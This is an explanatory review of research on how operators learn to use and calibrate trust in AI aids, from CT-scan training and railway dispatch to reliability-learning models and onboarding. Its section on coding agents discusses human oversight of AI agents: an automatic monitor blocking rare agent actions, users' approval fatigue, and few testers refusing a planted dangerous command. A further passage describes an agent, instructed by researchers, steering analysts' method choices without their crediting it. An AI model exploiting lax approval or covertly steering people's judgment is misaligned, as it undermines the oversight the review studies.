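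A much larger pair of experiments did test skill, and the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that recommendations prevent learning. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to tell cancerous from benign lung nodules on CT scans. In the first experiment, 336 trainees heard a one-hour lecture and then attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the workshop included an AI program's output: an outline around the nodule, the estimated probability that it was cancerous, and measurements such as its size. All the trainees then judged 30 new scans, and half of each group had the program's help.

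Among trainees who judged the scans without help, those who had seen the AI's output in the workshop were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the others. That is one more correct scan in 30 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.2 to 6.3 percentage points). The gain came entirely from benign nodules. The trainees who had seen the AI's output caught slightly fewer cancers, though that difference could easily be chance. In a hospital, a missed cancer usually matters more than a false alarm, so the higher accuracy overstates the benefit.

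In the second experiment, some of the 240 new trainees had the program's help with the first 15 scans and none with the last 15. They did better on the last 15 than trainees who had never had help. They had learned from an aid that gave its prediction as they made each decision, even though the same arrangement had taught people almost nothing about meals.

The material may explain the difference. A novice looking at a CT scan does not know which details matter, and an outline on the image points them out. The trainee still has to look at the nodule, whereas a participant in the meal experiment could ignore the sentence about avocados. The trainees also had a professional reason to learn. In other experiments, reviewed by He and colleagues, people did worse once they lost access to AI, and the losses were concentrated among those who had received complete solutions rather than hints.

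These findings are about beginners acquiring a skill, and they do not show that the same display would help an experienced radiologist keep one. Some beginners also will not use what an aid offers. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports screen recordings of 12 clinicians using an aid that let them explore a patient's data. The nine senior clinicians searched the data much more thoroughly than the three juniors, who presumably had more to learn. Three juniors are too few to show how common such limited searching is among beginners.

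### The Supportive AI framework

Researchers in the AI4REALNET project have tried to plan for learning from the start. Their Supportive AI framework lists four ways in which an aid can help people learn, beyond recommending an action. A railway dispatcher, who reschedules trains after a disruption, might meet them as follows:

- **Transparency:** the aid provides information or an explanation, such as which trains a delay will affect.
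- **Exploration:** the dispatcher tries out different options in a simulation.
- **Animation:** the aid prompts the dispatcher to think, by asking a question or reporting an anomaly. (The word has nothing to do with moving pictures.)
- **Mirroring:** the aid shows dispatchers patterns in their own decisions, such as a habit of always giving priority to one kind of train.

Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, turned the list into a design method. Their four learning targets are decision-making and psychologist Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). They used Kolb's cycle for the learning process, in which a person has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general idea from it and tests that idea, which leads to a new experience.

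The four targets and four phases make 16 combinations, and Hamouche and colleagues suggested what an aid might do in each. The table gives one suggestion per combination, with the kinds of support they assigned to it (T for transparency, E for exploration, A for animation, M for mirroring).

| Target | Experience | Reflection | General idea | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Mark emerging bottlenecks (T) | Show where the operator looked (M) | Prompt the operator to write if-then rules (A) | Practise a new way of scanning the network safely (E) |
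| Comprehension | Show how disruptions are connected (T) | Compare the operator's priorities with the AI's (T, M) | Compare the operator's rules with the AI's (T, M) | Test another interpretation against past outcomes (E, A) |
| Projection | Show several possible futures (T, E) | Ask what led the operator to expect an outcome (A, M) | Show whether the operator's forecasts are too optimistic (M) | Change conditions in a simulation (T, E) |
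| Decision-making | Show the effects of each option (T, E) | Show which information the operator used or ignored (T, M) | Draft a rule from similar successful cases (T, E) | Compare two decisions in a simulation (E) |

The projection row might work like this for the dispatcher. Suppose an express is eight minutes late and approaching a junction that a freight train also needs. The aid shows two possible futures. If the freight train goes first, the express loses more time and misses its platform. If the freight train waits, a second one gets stuck behind it. The experience consists of the dispatcher letting the first freight train through and predicting that the express will arrive 12 minutes late.

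The express arrives 20 minutes late. The aid shows the dispatcher's prediction next to the outcome and asks which signs had led them to expect a shorter delay. On reflection, the dispatcher realises that they had thought about the junction but not about the occupied platform. The aid then shows how delays usually spread from this junction, along with the dispatcher's last 30 forecasts. Most of the forecasts that involved a platform were too optimistic. From this the dispatcher forms a rule to check the platform before judging a delay at the junction. They test the rule in a simulation with different trains and use it the next time a train is late.

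The aid can only do this if it has a record of what the dispatcher predicted, so dispatchers would have to state their predictions during normal work. Showing where an operator looked would require eye tracking. Some of the suggestions could also defeat their purpose. An aid that marks every emerging bottleneck may teach a beginner what one looks like, much as the outlines on the CT scans seem to have done, but it may also mean that an experienced operator no longer has to look for them. An aid could avoid this by adding the marks only after the operator has searched, but participants in the meal experiment did not learn more when they made their own choice first.

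Hamouche and colleagues call their paper conceptual. It reports no trial, so it does not show that any of the 16 combinations helps operators learn, or that an aid needs to cover all four phases. They said the project was building such functions and would evaluate them. The project's progress report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes an evaluation plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The plan includes ways to measure workload and trust, but the report gives no results on what operators learned.

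### Evaluative AI and GridOptions

Evaluative AI is a simpler alternative, and a grid control room already uses a form of it. It presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the operator to weigh it, whereas an ordinary aid recommends one option for the operator to accept or reject. For an overloaded power line, an evaluative aid might show that one plan removes the overload but needs five switching operations, while another needs only one but leaves little margin if a second line fails.

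According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions, the tool at the grid operator TenneT, applies this idea. It searches for good plans that differ from one another, so that the human operator has real alternatives to compare. They argue that this uses the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool.

Some evidence from elsewhere supports the claim about excessive reliance. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people followed a language model's wrong verdicts less often when they saw both reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false. The case for learning is more indirect. Operators who have to weigh the evidence cannot skip it, much like the people who saw only an explanation about the meals. But because the tool still comes up with the plans, operators get practice in comparing remedies and little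 practice in devising one. They would need that skill if the tool failed or its list left out the best plan.

### When operators have time to learn

Buçinca and colleagues note that several designs that make people think take longer to use than a plain recommendation, and that people tend to dislike getting the AI's advice only after they have made a decision. But such aids don't always demand extra effort. Participants in the exercise experiment found contrastive explanations no more mentally demanding than ordinary ones, and the people with a map but no arrows found their way just as well. The explanations did add to the workload of the ship's officers, perhaps because they had to follow moving vessels while they read.

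The time an operator can spare depends on the decision. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last time to decide" for grid operators, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:20 and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output. The operator has to decide by 14:08. If the alarm sounds at 14:03, the operator has five minutes, and answering a question about their reasoning would use up some of that time. Railway dispatchers also have only minutes in an emergency, but air traffic supervisors can plan some changes to their airspace one or two hours ahead, and operators using GridOptions may have longer still.

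The same aid could therefore behave differently depending on the deadline. With hours to spare, it could show the evidence and hold back its recommendation, or let the operator test plans in a simulation. With minutes left, it could recommend an action immediately and explain it later. Hamouche and colleagues suggest replaying past conflicts so that operators can study which cues they noticed and which they missed. A control room could run these replays on a quiet shift, and the operators would already know how each conflict turned out.

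## How do operators judge from experience how reliable a system is?

When operators replay an old conflict, they can also see whether the aid's advice was right. By keeping even a rough count over many cases, they can estimate the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which it is right. They need their own estimate because a supplier's published average can go out of date. In experiments where the aid fails often and participants find out about every failure, their estimates track its actual reliability fairly well. At work, however, many systems fail rarely, and operators never hear about some failures.

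### Three experiments on classifying ships

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments on this question by Hutchinson and colleagues. The participants were 260 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. Strickland and colleagues left out 20 who did not seem to be taking the ratings seriously, for example because they gave long runs of 0%, 50% or 100%, leaving 240 for analysis.

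The students used a set of rules to sort ships on a sea chart into six types, such as cargo vessel. For each ship, a student chose a type, rated their confidence, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The computer then showed the correct answer, and the student used a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to be right about the next ship. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed during the task, and nobody warned the students.

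| Experiment | Condition | How often the aid was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 ships) | High start | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% |
| 1 | Low start | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% |
| 2 (160 ships) | Constant | 75% throughout |
| 2 | High start | 95%, then 55%, switching every 40 ships |
| 2 | Low start | 55%, then 95%, switching every 40 ships |
| 3 (160 ships) | Small drop | 90% for 40 ships, 70% for 40, then 90% |
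| 3 | Medium drop | 90% for 40 ships, 50% for 40, then 90% |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40 ships, 30% for 40, then 90% |

In the third experiment, the experimenters told the students at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time. In the other two, the students had only their own experience to judge it by.

On average, the ratings moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. They also showed a strong recency effect, meaning that the aid's latest answer strongly influenced the next rating. This was a slight mistake in these experiments, because the experimenters had fixed the number of correct answers in each small block of ships. After an error, the next answer was slightly more likely to be right, yet the students lowered their ratings. In many real settings, errors come in clusters, so it makes sense to react strongly to the latest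 one. Strickland and colleagues give the example of an attack on an aid that has long worked well. An operator who weighed the aid's whole record equally would take far too long to notice the attack.

### Two ways to update an estimate

The delta rule is a simple model of learning in which a person corrects their estimate a little after every case:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + α(*c*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁)

Here *r*ₜ is the estimate after case *t*, and *c*ₜ is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves from its previous value toward *c*ₜ. With α = 0.1, an operator who puts the aid's reliability at 0.95 and then sees an error lowers the estimate to 0.855. A correct answer would have raised it only to 0.955, because the operator expected it. Each case loses weight as new ones arrive, so the estimate is an average weighted toward recent cases.

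The beta-binomial model describes someone who assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability and counts successes and failures to find it. Their belief is a beta distribution, Beta(*p* + *N*₁, *q* + *N*₀), where *N*₁ is the number of correct answers so far and *N*₀ the number of errors. The numbers *p* and *q* stand for what they believed beforehand. Their best estimate is the mean of the distribution:

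*r*ₜ = (*p* + *N*₁) / (*p* + *q* + *N*₁ + *N*₀)

If *p* and *q* are both 1, the person starts with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The order of the cases makes no difference.

Suppose an aid is right in 95% of 40 cases and then, without warning, in 55% of the next 40. A delta-rule learner who starts the second phase with an estimate of 0.95 and a learning rate of α = 0.1 has an expected estimate of 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.9ⁿ after *n* more cases, which is about 0.69 after ten. A beta-binomial learner who began with a uniform prior has already counted 38 successes and two failures, so after ten more cases, with 5.5 successes on average, their expected estimate is still 44.5/52, or about 0.86.

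| | True reliability | Delta rule | Beta-binomial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of the first 40 cases | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 10 cases after the drop | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 40 cases after the drop | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The harm from these errors depends on how well the operator could do without the aid. Take an operator who is right 70% of the time alone and follows the aid whenever they think it is more accurate than that. The delta-rule learner stops following the aid after about ten cases and loses one or two correct decisions in the meantime. The beta-binomial learner follows it for all 40 cases and loses about six. If the bad phase comes first, the error is to keep ignoring the aid after it has improved. Once the aid's accuracy has risen to 95%, the beta-binomial learner ignores it for another 26 cases and loses six or seven correct decisions, while the delta-rule learner starts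 following it after about five cases.

Fast learning makes the operator's estimate less accurate when the aid's reliability hasn't changed. If an aid is right 75% of the time and its errors come at random, the delta-rule estimate typically stays about ten percentage points off, however long the operator uses the aid. The operator would sometimes ignore an aid that is better than they are. The beta-binomial estimate is typically within about three points after 160 cases. No single learning rate is best both when reliability changes and when it stays the same, and the operator doesn't know in advance which will happen. The consequences of errors also matter. In a control room, an estimate that is too low leads to some minutes of unnecessary checking, while one that is too high could lead the operator to miss an overload.

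### Which model fitted the students

Strickland and colleagues fitted seven learning models, and one model without learning, to each student's series of ratings. They scored the models on how closely they fit the ratings, with a penalty for extra parameters. A "two-kernel" version of the delta rule scored best in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, another model scored best because of one student's unusual answers.

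In the two-kernel model, a person keeps two estimates of reliability at once, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They normally report the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two are far enough apart, since a large gap suggests that something has changed. In the condition that began at 95% reliability, the average learning rate was 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average gap needed for a switch was 0.30. Suppose both estimates are 0.95 when the aid makes an error. The slow one falls to 0.92 and the fast one to 0.62, so the gap is just large enough and the student reports 0.62. If the aid is right about the next ship, the fast estimate rises to 0.75, the gap falls below 0.30, and the student reports 0.92 again.

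A single delta rule can't reproduce this pattern. A learning rate high enough to produce the sharp reaction to one error would also make the student forget the previous phase too quickly. The slow estimate helps explain the lag, because after 40 cases at 55% it would still be at 0.67 on average.

In the "if it ain't broke" model, people keep their estimate of an aid's reliability until the evidence against it is strong. They then decide whether the reliability has changed, and if they think it has, they make a new estimate from the cases since the change. They can also later decide that a change they had inferred did not happen. Their ratings move in steps, with long flat stretches between them.

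One model fit clearly better than the others for 83% of the students. Among these students, one of the two delta rules fit best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, the "if it ain't broke" model for 9% to 37%, and the beta-binomial model for at most 9%. A constant estimate with no learning fit best for 7% to 47%, with the 47% in the condition where reliability had the small drop, from 90% to 70%. Strickland and colleagues note that students best described this way may not have been trying to learn, which is plausible for undergraduates working for course credit. Still, that drop tripled the number of errors, from four in 40 ships to 12, and many ratings did not reflect it.

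The result may depend partly on the slider, which returned to 50% before every rating, so the students had to move it each time. In earlier experiments that supported stepwise learning, the slider stayed where the person had left it, which made doing nothing the easiest response. The students also had no other task and saw at most 160 cases. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts who have seen thousands of cases may come to resemble the "if it ain't broke" model and stop updating their estimates until something striking happens. The aid's errors were also unrelated to the kind of ship, so the students could learn how often it failed but had no pattern of failure to discover.

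### From estimates to checking

Rating an aid on a slider takes little effort, but checking it takes time away from other work. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, studied how people choose between checking an aid and continuing with another task. Their 41 participants, all university students, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while also looking for human figures in four photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and the students could either act on this or switch displays to check the photographs. The aid was right in 80 of 100 ten-second trials. Its alarms were correct 70% of the time and its all-clears 84%, but the students had to work this out from the feedback after each trial.

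They checked the photographs less often over time. They acted on 29% of alarms without checking in the first 25 trials and on 54% in the last 25. For all-clears, the figure rose from 44% to 65%.

These averages were moving towards the aid's actual reliability, but few of the students behaved like the average. In the last 25 trials, 16 of the 41 acted on more than nine in ten alarms without checking, and 15 did so on fewer than one in ten. (The second group could include students who checked every alarm as well as students who ignored them.) Most of the students had settled on a fixed habit, but a manager who looked only at the group's average would wrongly conclude that they had adjusted their checking to the aid.

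The habit wasn't necessarily bad. The students' scores for finding threats stayed about the same, while their scores on the joystick task rose from 156 to 202 points as they spent more time on it. But they lost at most five points for missing a threat. The experiment does not show whether people would keep checking when a miss could injure someone.

### Failures too rare to meet

The aids in these experiments made an error at least every 20 cases or so, which gave people many errors to learn from. Suppose an aid fails at random once in 1,000 cases. The chance of seeing no failure in 500 uses is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. For an aid that fails once in 10,000 cases, the chance is 95%. Most users of either aid would therefore see 500 correct answers, although one aid fails ten times as often as the other. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of the first aid, an operator would need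 about 3,000 uses, or 150 working days at 20 uses a day.

Even an operator who sees a failure may forget it too soon. Suppose an operator learns by the delta rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, and thinks the aid is almost perfect. One failure lowers their estimate of its reliability to 0.90, but after 44 correct answers in a row they again estimate the chance of failure at below one in 1,000. Because failures are 1,000 cases apart on average, this operator would be too cautious for a few dozen cases and too confident for most of the rest. A beta-binomial learner, who was very slow to notice the drop from 95% to 55%, does better here. After 500 correct answers, they still expect a failure about once in 500 cases. These predictions are extrapolations, because Hutchinson and colleagues did not test an aid that was more than 95% reliable for a whole phase, and people may react differently to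 a rare, shocking failure than to one of several errors in an afternoon.

An organisation that pools its records can detect failures too rare for any one operator to be likely to see. AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, provide an extreme case. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the AI company Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions that its internal agents made in August 2026 and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month, but a person who watched 500 decisions would have had a 99% chance of seeing none. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the monitor may have missed some harmful ones. Trainers can also stage rare failures so that operators encounter them sooner.

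### Cases that nobody checks

The students learned the correct answer for every ship, but an operator who accepts a system's advice without checking often never finds out whether it was right. Suppose that an aid is right 90% of the time and an operator checks one case in five, chosen at random. If they count the unchecked cases as successes because nothing seemed to go wrong, they will see errors in only 2% of cases and think the aid is 98% reliable. If they count only the cases they checked, their estimate will be right on average, but they will need five times as many cases to make it as precise as if they had checked every one. An operator who checks few cases is especially likely to miss rare failures. If an aid fails once in 1,000 cases, an operator who checks 50 of 500 cases has a 95% chance of finding no failures.

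Operators pay more attention to alarms than to silence, which further distorts their judgment of a system's reliability. In Schuler and Yang's 100 trials, the aid gave 21 correct alarms and nine false ones, and it missed 11 threats. An operator who checked every alarm but no all-clears, and got no feedback afterwards, would discover all nine false alarms and none of the 11 misses. They would think the alarms mediocre and the all-clears perfect, even though omission errors come from the all-clears they never check.

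Operators who check less also discover fewer failures, which seems to justify checking even less. In a model that Farrell and Lewandowsky published in 2000, operators became complacent because they learned not to respond while the automation was on. Strickland and colleagues add that busy operators may stop tracking a system's performance and fall back on their earlier judgement of it. If so, operators would stop learning about the system when they rely on it most.

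Too little trust can similarly sustain itself. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of a search task in which people chose between two helpers. An automated assistant pointed to the target immediately but was right only 70% of the time, while a human "Commander" was always right but took five seconds. The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome, and gives the most weight to recent and frequent experiences. Its estimate of the assistant's reliability was comparable to the ratings people gave after the same amount of experience. In such a task, a person who switches to the Commander after a run of errors by the assistant gets no new evidence about the assistant, so they might keep avoiding it long after it has improved.

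### How people supervise coding agents

Some evidence now comes from everyday use. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of people who use Claude Code, its coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code on a user's computer, so the user is its operator. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could let it approve its own actions.

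According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

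That is a reasonable way to supervise, and the figures are consistent with it, but they also fit less favorable explanations. The study, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes the shift as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some of it may come from users who change the default setting to suit their preferences. People who dislike the agent probably give up before they reach 750 sessions, so experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

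The higher rate of interruptions does not by itself show better oversight. New users can stop the agent by refusing a command at the permission prompt, which does not count as an interruption, so the two groups' interruptions measure different things. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder jobs, or interrupt because they have changed their minds. Most importantly, the count leaves out harmful actions that nobody stopped, so comparing users' oversight requires knowing which actions were harmful. For example, if an agent takes two harmful actions in 100, a user who interrupts five times and catches both supervises it better than one who interrupts nine times and catches neither.

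Approval rates are also weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But most commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too.

A later test avoided this problem by planting a known danger. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without knowing what it was measuring, and at some point in the session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. According to ITmedia's Japanese report on the test, *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, about 17% of testers caught the command early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers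 had presumably seen only harmless commands until then, so each prompt gave them more reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

The test has problems. Anthropic published it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced a feature that replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check, so the company had an interest in showing that people check badly. The testers also worked in an environment where a dangerous command could not damage anything of their own. Each of them saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. People evidently do look at some of what they are asked to approve, though they may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than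 because they spotted a danger.

In other work there may be no error to spot. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, gives more detail. The analysts had to decide whether a fictional farm advice programme should expand, which involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the researchers picked one of two reasonable options at random and instructed the agent to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with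 them.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the analysts could not learn from the outcome how good its advice was, because nothing would have shown them if the other option was better. Many may also have lost track of which ideas were the agent's. Afterwards, 77% of them used its arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said that an argument had come from the AI. Some may have remembered the source without mentioning it, but an analyst who has forgotten it will not count the result for or against the agent when deciding how much to trust it next time.

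## How do operators learn in which situations a system fails?

An operator who tracks an aid's results over many cases learns how often it is right overall, but not when to distrust it. Suppose an aid is right in 95% of ordinary cases, which make up 90% of the total, and in 45% of unusual ones. Overall, it is right 90% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45). The operator, working alone, is right in 70% of both kinds. An operator who knows only the overall figure will sensibly follow the aid every time and be right in 90% of cases. One who takes over only in the unusual cases will be right in 92.5% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70), which removes a quarter of the errors.

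This works only if the operator can tell unusual cases from ordinary ones. Taking over raises the chance of a correct decision by 25 percentage points in an unusual case and lowers it by 25 points in an ordinary one. The operator therefore gains only if more than half of the cases they take over are unusual. Because ordinary cases are nine times as common, an operator who takes over every unusual case but also one in nine ordinary cases does no better than one who always follows the aid.

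Operators can see many cases without noticing that an aid fails more often in one kind. In 100 cases, the aid makes an average of 5.5 errors in the ten unusual cases and 4.5 in the 90 ordinary ones, so its error rates are 55% and 5%. An operator who remembers only the errors will find them split almost evenly between the two kinds and may conclude that the kind of case makes no difference. To notice the difference in rates, the operator has to remember the successes as well.

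Railway signallers in Britain rely on automation selectively. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers who supervise Automatic Route Setting, a system that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The system does not show in advance which route it will choose, so signallers use their experience to judge when to step in. They rarely switch it off, but they often block or force a particular decision. Their trust depended most on understanding the automation, whereas in most laboratory studies trust depends mainly on how reliable and competent the automation is. The study compared the signallers' activity with their answers to a questionnaire, so it does not show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

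### Simple and consistent error boundaries

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested what makes a boundary easy to learn. Crowd workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers who accepted Marvin's judgement gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which gave them the correct answer but earned them nothing. The defects were random, so workers could not learn to spot them. They could learn only which objects Marvin misjudged, for example every small circle.

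One worker's record shows how roundabout this learning can be. After a costly mistake, she stopped accepting Marvin's answers about small red circles but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones, and lost more money. She learned to override those too, then mistakenly accepted an answer about a small red circle again. Only after that did she treat all small circles as a problem, whatever their colour.

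Workers earned more when one rule covered all the errors (say, red squares) than when they needed two (red squares and small circles). They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. But when a single rule covered all the errors, workers did better if it named more features. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors being more specific.

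Marvin's errors were also harder to learn when they followed the rule less consistently. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin erred on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others. But they hardly improved when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and also on 15% of those that didn't, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

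The payoffs may explain part of that failure. For objects outside the rule, accepting Marvin's answer was still the best choice, but it now earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, with an occasional loss of 16 cents. A worker who had learned the boundary might have chosen not to accept Marvin's answer to avoid the risk of that loss.

Trained models usually err on both sides of any simple rule, so this last condition is the most realistic. In other respects the workers had an easier job than most operators, because the objects had few features and they got feedback after every round. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to exclude people who weren't trying, but this probably also excluded some who tried and failed. Later research has added little. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper, notes that few earlier studies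 compared different patterns of AI errors.

Operators who know when a system fails can sometimes prevent those situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a simulated battle in which researchers had planted failures in the AI. In one version, the AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this rule could use their own troops to draw enemies out of that corner.

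### When an update moves the boundary

Knowing when a system fails helps an operator only as long as the system keeps failing in the same situations. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an AI that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. A doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients.

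The researchers tested this with 150 rounds of the Marvin game. After 75 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might go from erring on all blue squares to erring only on small ones. For others, it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The first group earned more than workers whose Marvin had not changed, but the second group earned less, even though their AI had become more accurate. Their performance later stabilised, so at least part of the loss came from the time they needed to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

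Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Researchers scored updates by the share of the old model's correct answers that the new version kept, so a score of 1 means that the update added no new errors. They tested models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained each model on 200 examples, then trained a new version on 5,000. The new versions performed better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old correct answers. This increase in training data is larger than in many real updates, so the scores may exaggerate the usual disruption.

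A developer can reduce the disruption by changing how the new version learns. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty for errors on cases the old version got right:

*L*ₜₒₜₐₗ = *L* + λ*D*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, *D* is the loss on those cases alone, and λ sets how much weight they get. In their simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance much more. The method protects every old correct answer equally, whether or not operators have learned to rely on it.

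### Choosing examples to teach

Learning where a system fails by trial and error is dangerous when an error can harm a patient. The alternative is onboarding, which means instruction before first use on what an AI system does well and badly. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a study of people who played a game with an AI partner, concluded that people need to analyse how the system behaves as well as learn about the technology.

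Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for choosing the cases to teach. They assume that people start with a habit, such as relying on the AI when they feel unsure. After studying an example, people apply its lesson to cases that seem similar enough and keep their old habit for the rest. An example therefore teaches something about a whole region of similar cases. The method works as follows:

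1. For each case in a collection with known answers, estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. For each possible example, and each possible size of the region around it, calculate how many errors a person would avoid by applying the lesson there.
3. Add the example that avoids the most errors to the lesson plan, then repeat the calculation for the next one.

The algorithm can also require that all the cases in a region call for the same choice. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the method reduces errors by at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) as much as the best possible set of examples would. The proof applies to a learner who behaves exactly as the model assumes.

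They then tried the method on crowd workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, such as football or musicians. For each of nine examples, a worker answered the question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. The worker next saw two contrasting cases and the words most typical of the region, and then wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. After the nine examples, the worker took a test of 15 new questions.

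Of the 50 workers who had these lessons, 25 wrote the right rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the real topic was musicians. Another 50 workers saw examples chosen by an older method, and their lessons did not describe the regions. Of these workers, 14 wrote the right rules.

Workers who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, compared with 53.5 for those who didn't. (The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.) The rules may have helped, but more careful workers are probably also better at both writing rules and answering questions. All 50 taught workers together scored 58.2, about the same as the 57.6 of workers who had no lessons. However, the taught workers were at a disadvantage, because only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Half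 of the taught workers failed to learn the boundary, even though it was far cleaner than most real ones.

### Describing the weak spots in words

Because many workers had described the regions wrongly, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a language model write the descriptions. They first recorded how well people did the task alone and when they relied on the AI without training. An algorithm then represented each case as a point, with similar cases close together, and searched for regions where people lost the most correct answers because they tended to ignore an AI that was better than they were or follow one that was worse.

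The language model wrote a first description of each region from 15 cases inside it and five outside. The program then looked for counterexamples, either a case outside the region that matched the description or a case inside that matched it poorly, and the model used them to revise the description. One region consisted of pictures of motorways at night with no cars. The first description covered the road, the darkness and the weather but not the absence of cars. The program found a counterexample, a picture of a busy city street at night, and later descriptions mentioned clear, uncongested roads.

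In the lessons, people tried a case from each region and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the region's description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and the accuracy of people and the AI in that region. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Crowd workers took the lessons for one of two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred road images or answering multiple-choice exam questions. During the test, some also saw recommendations on whether to use the AI for each case.

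| Condition | Traffic lights, % correct | Exam questions, % correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

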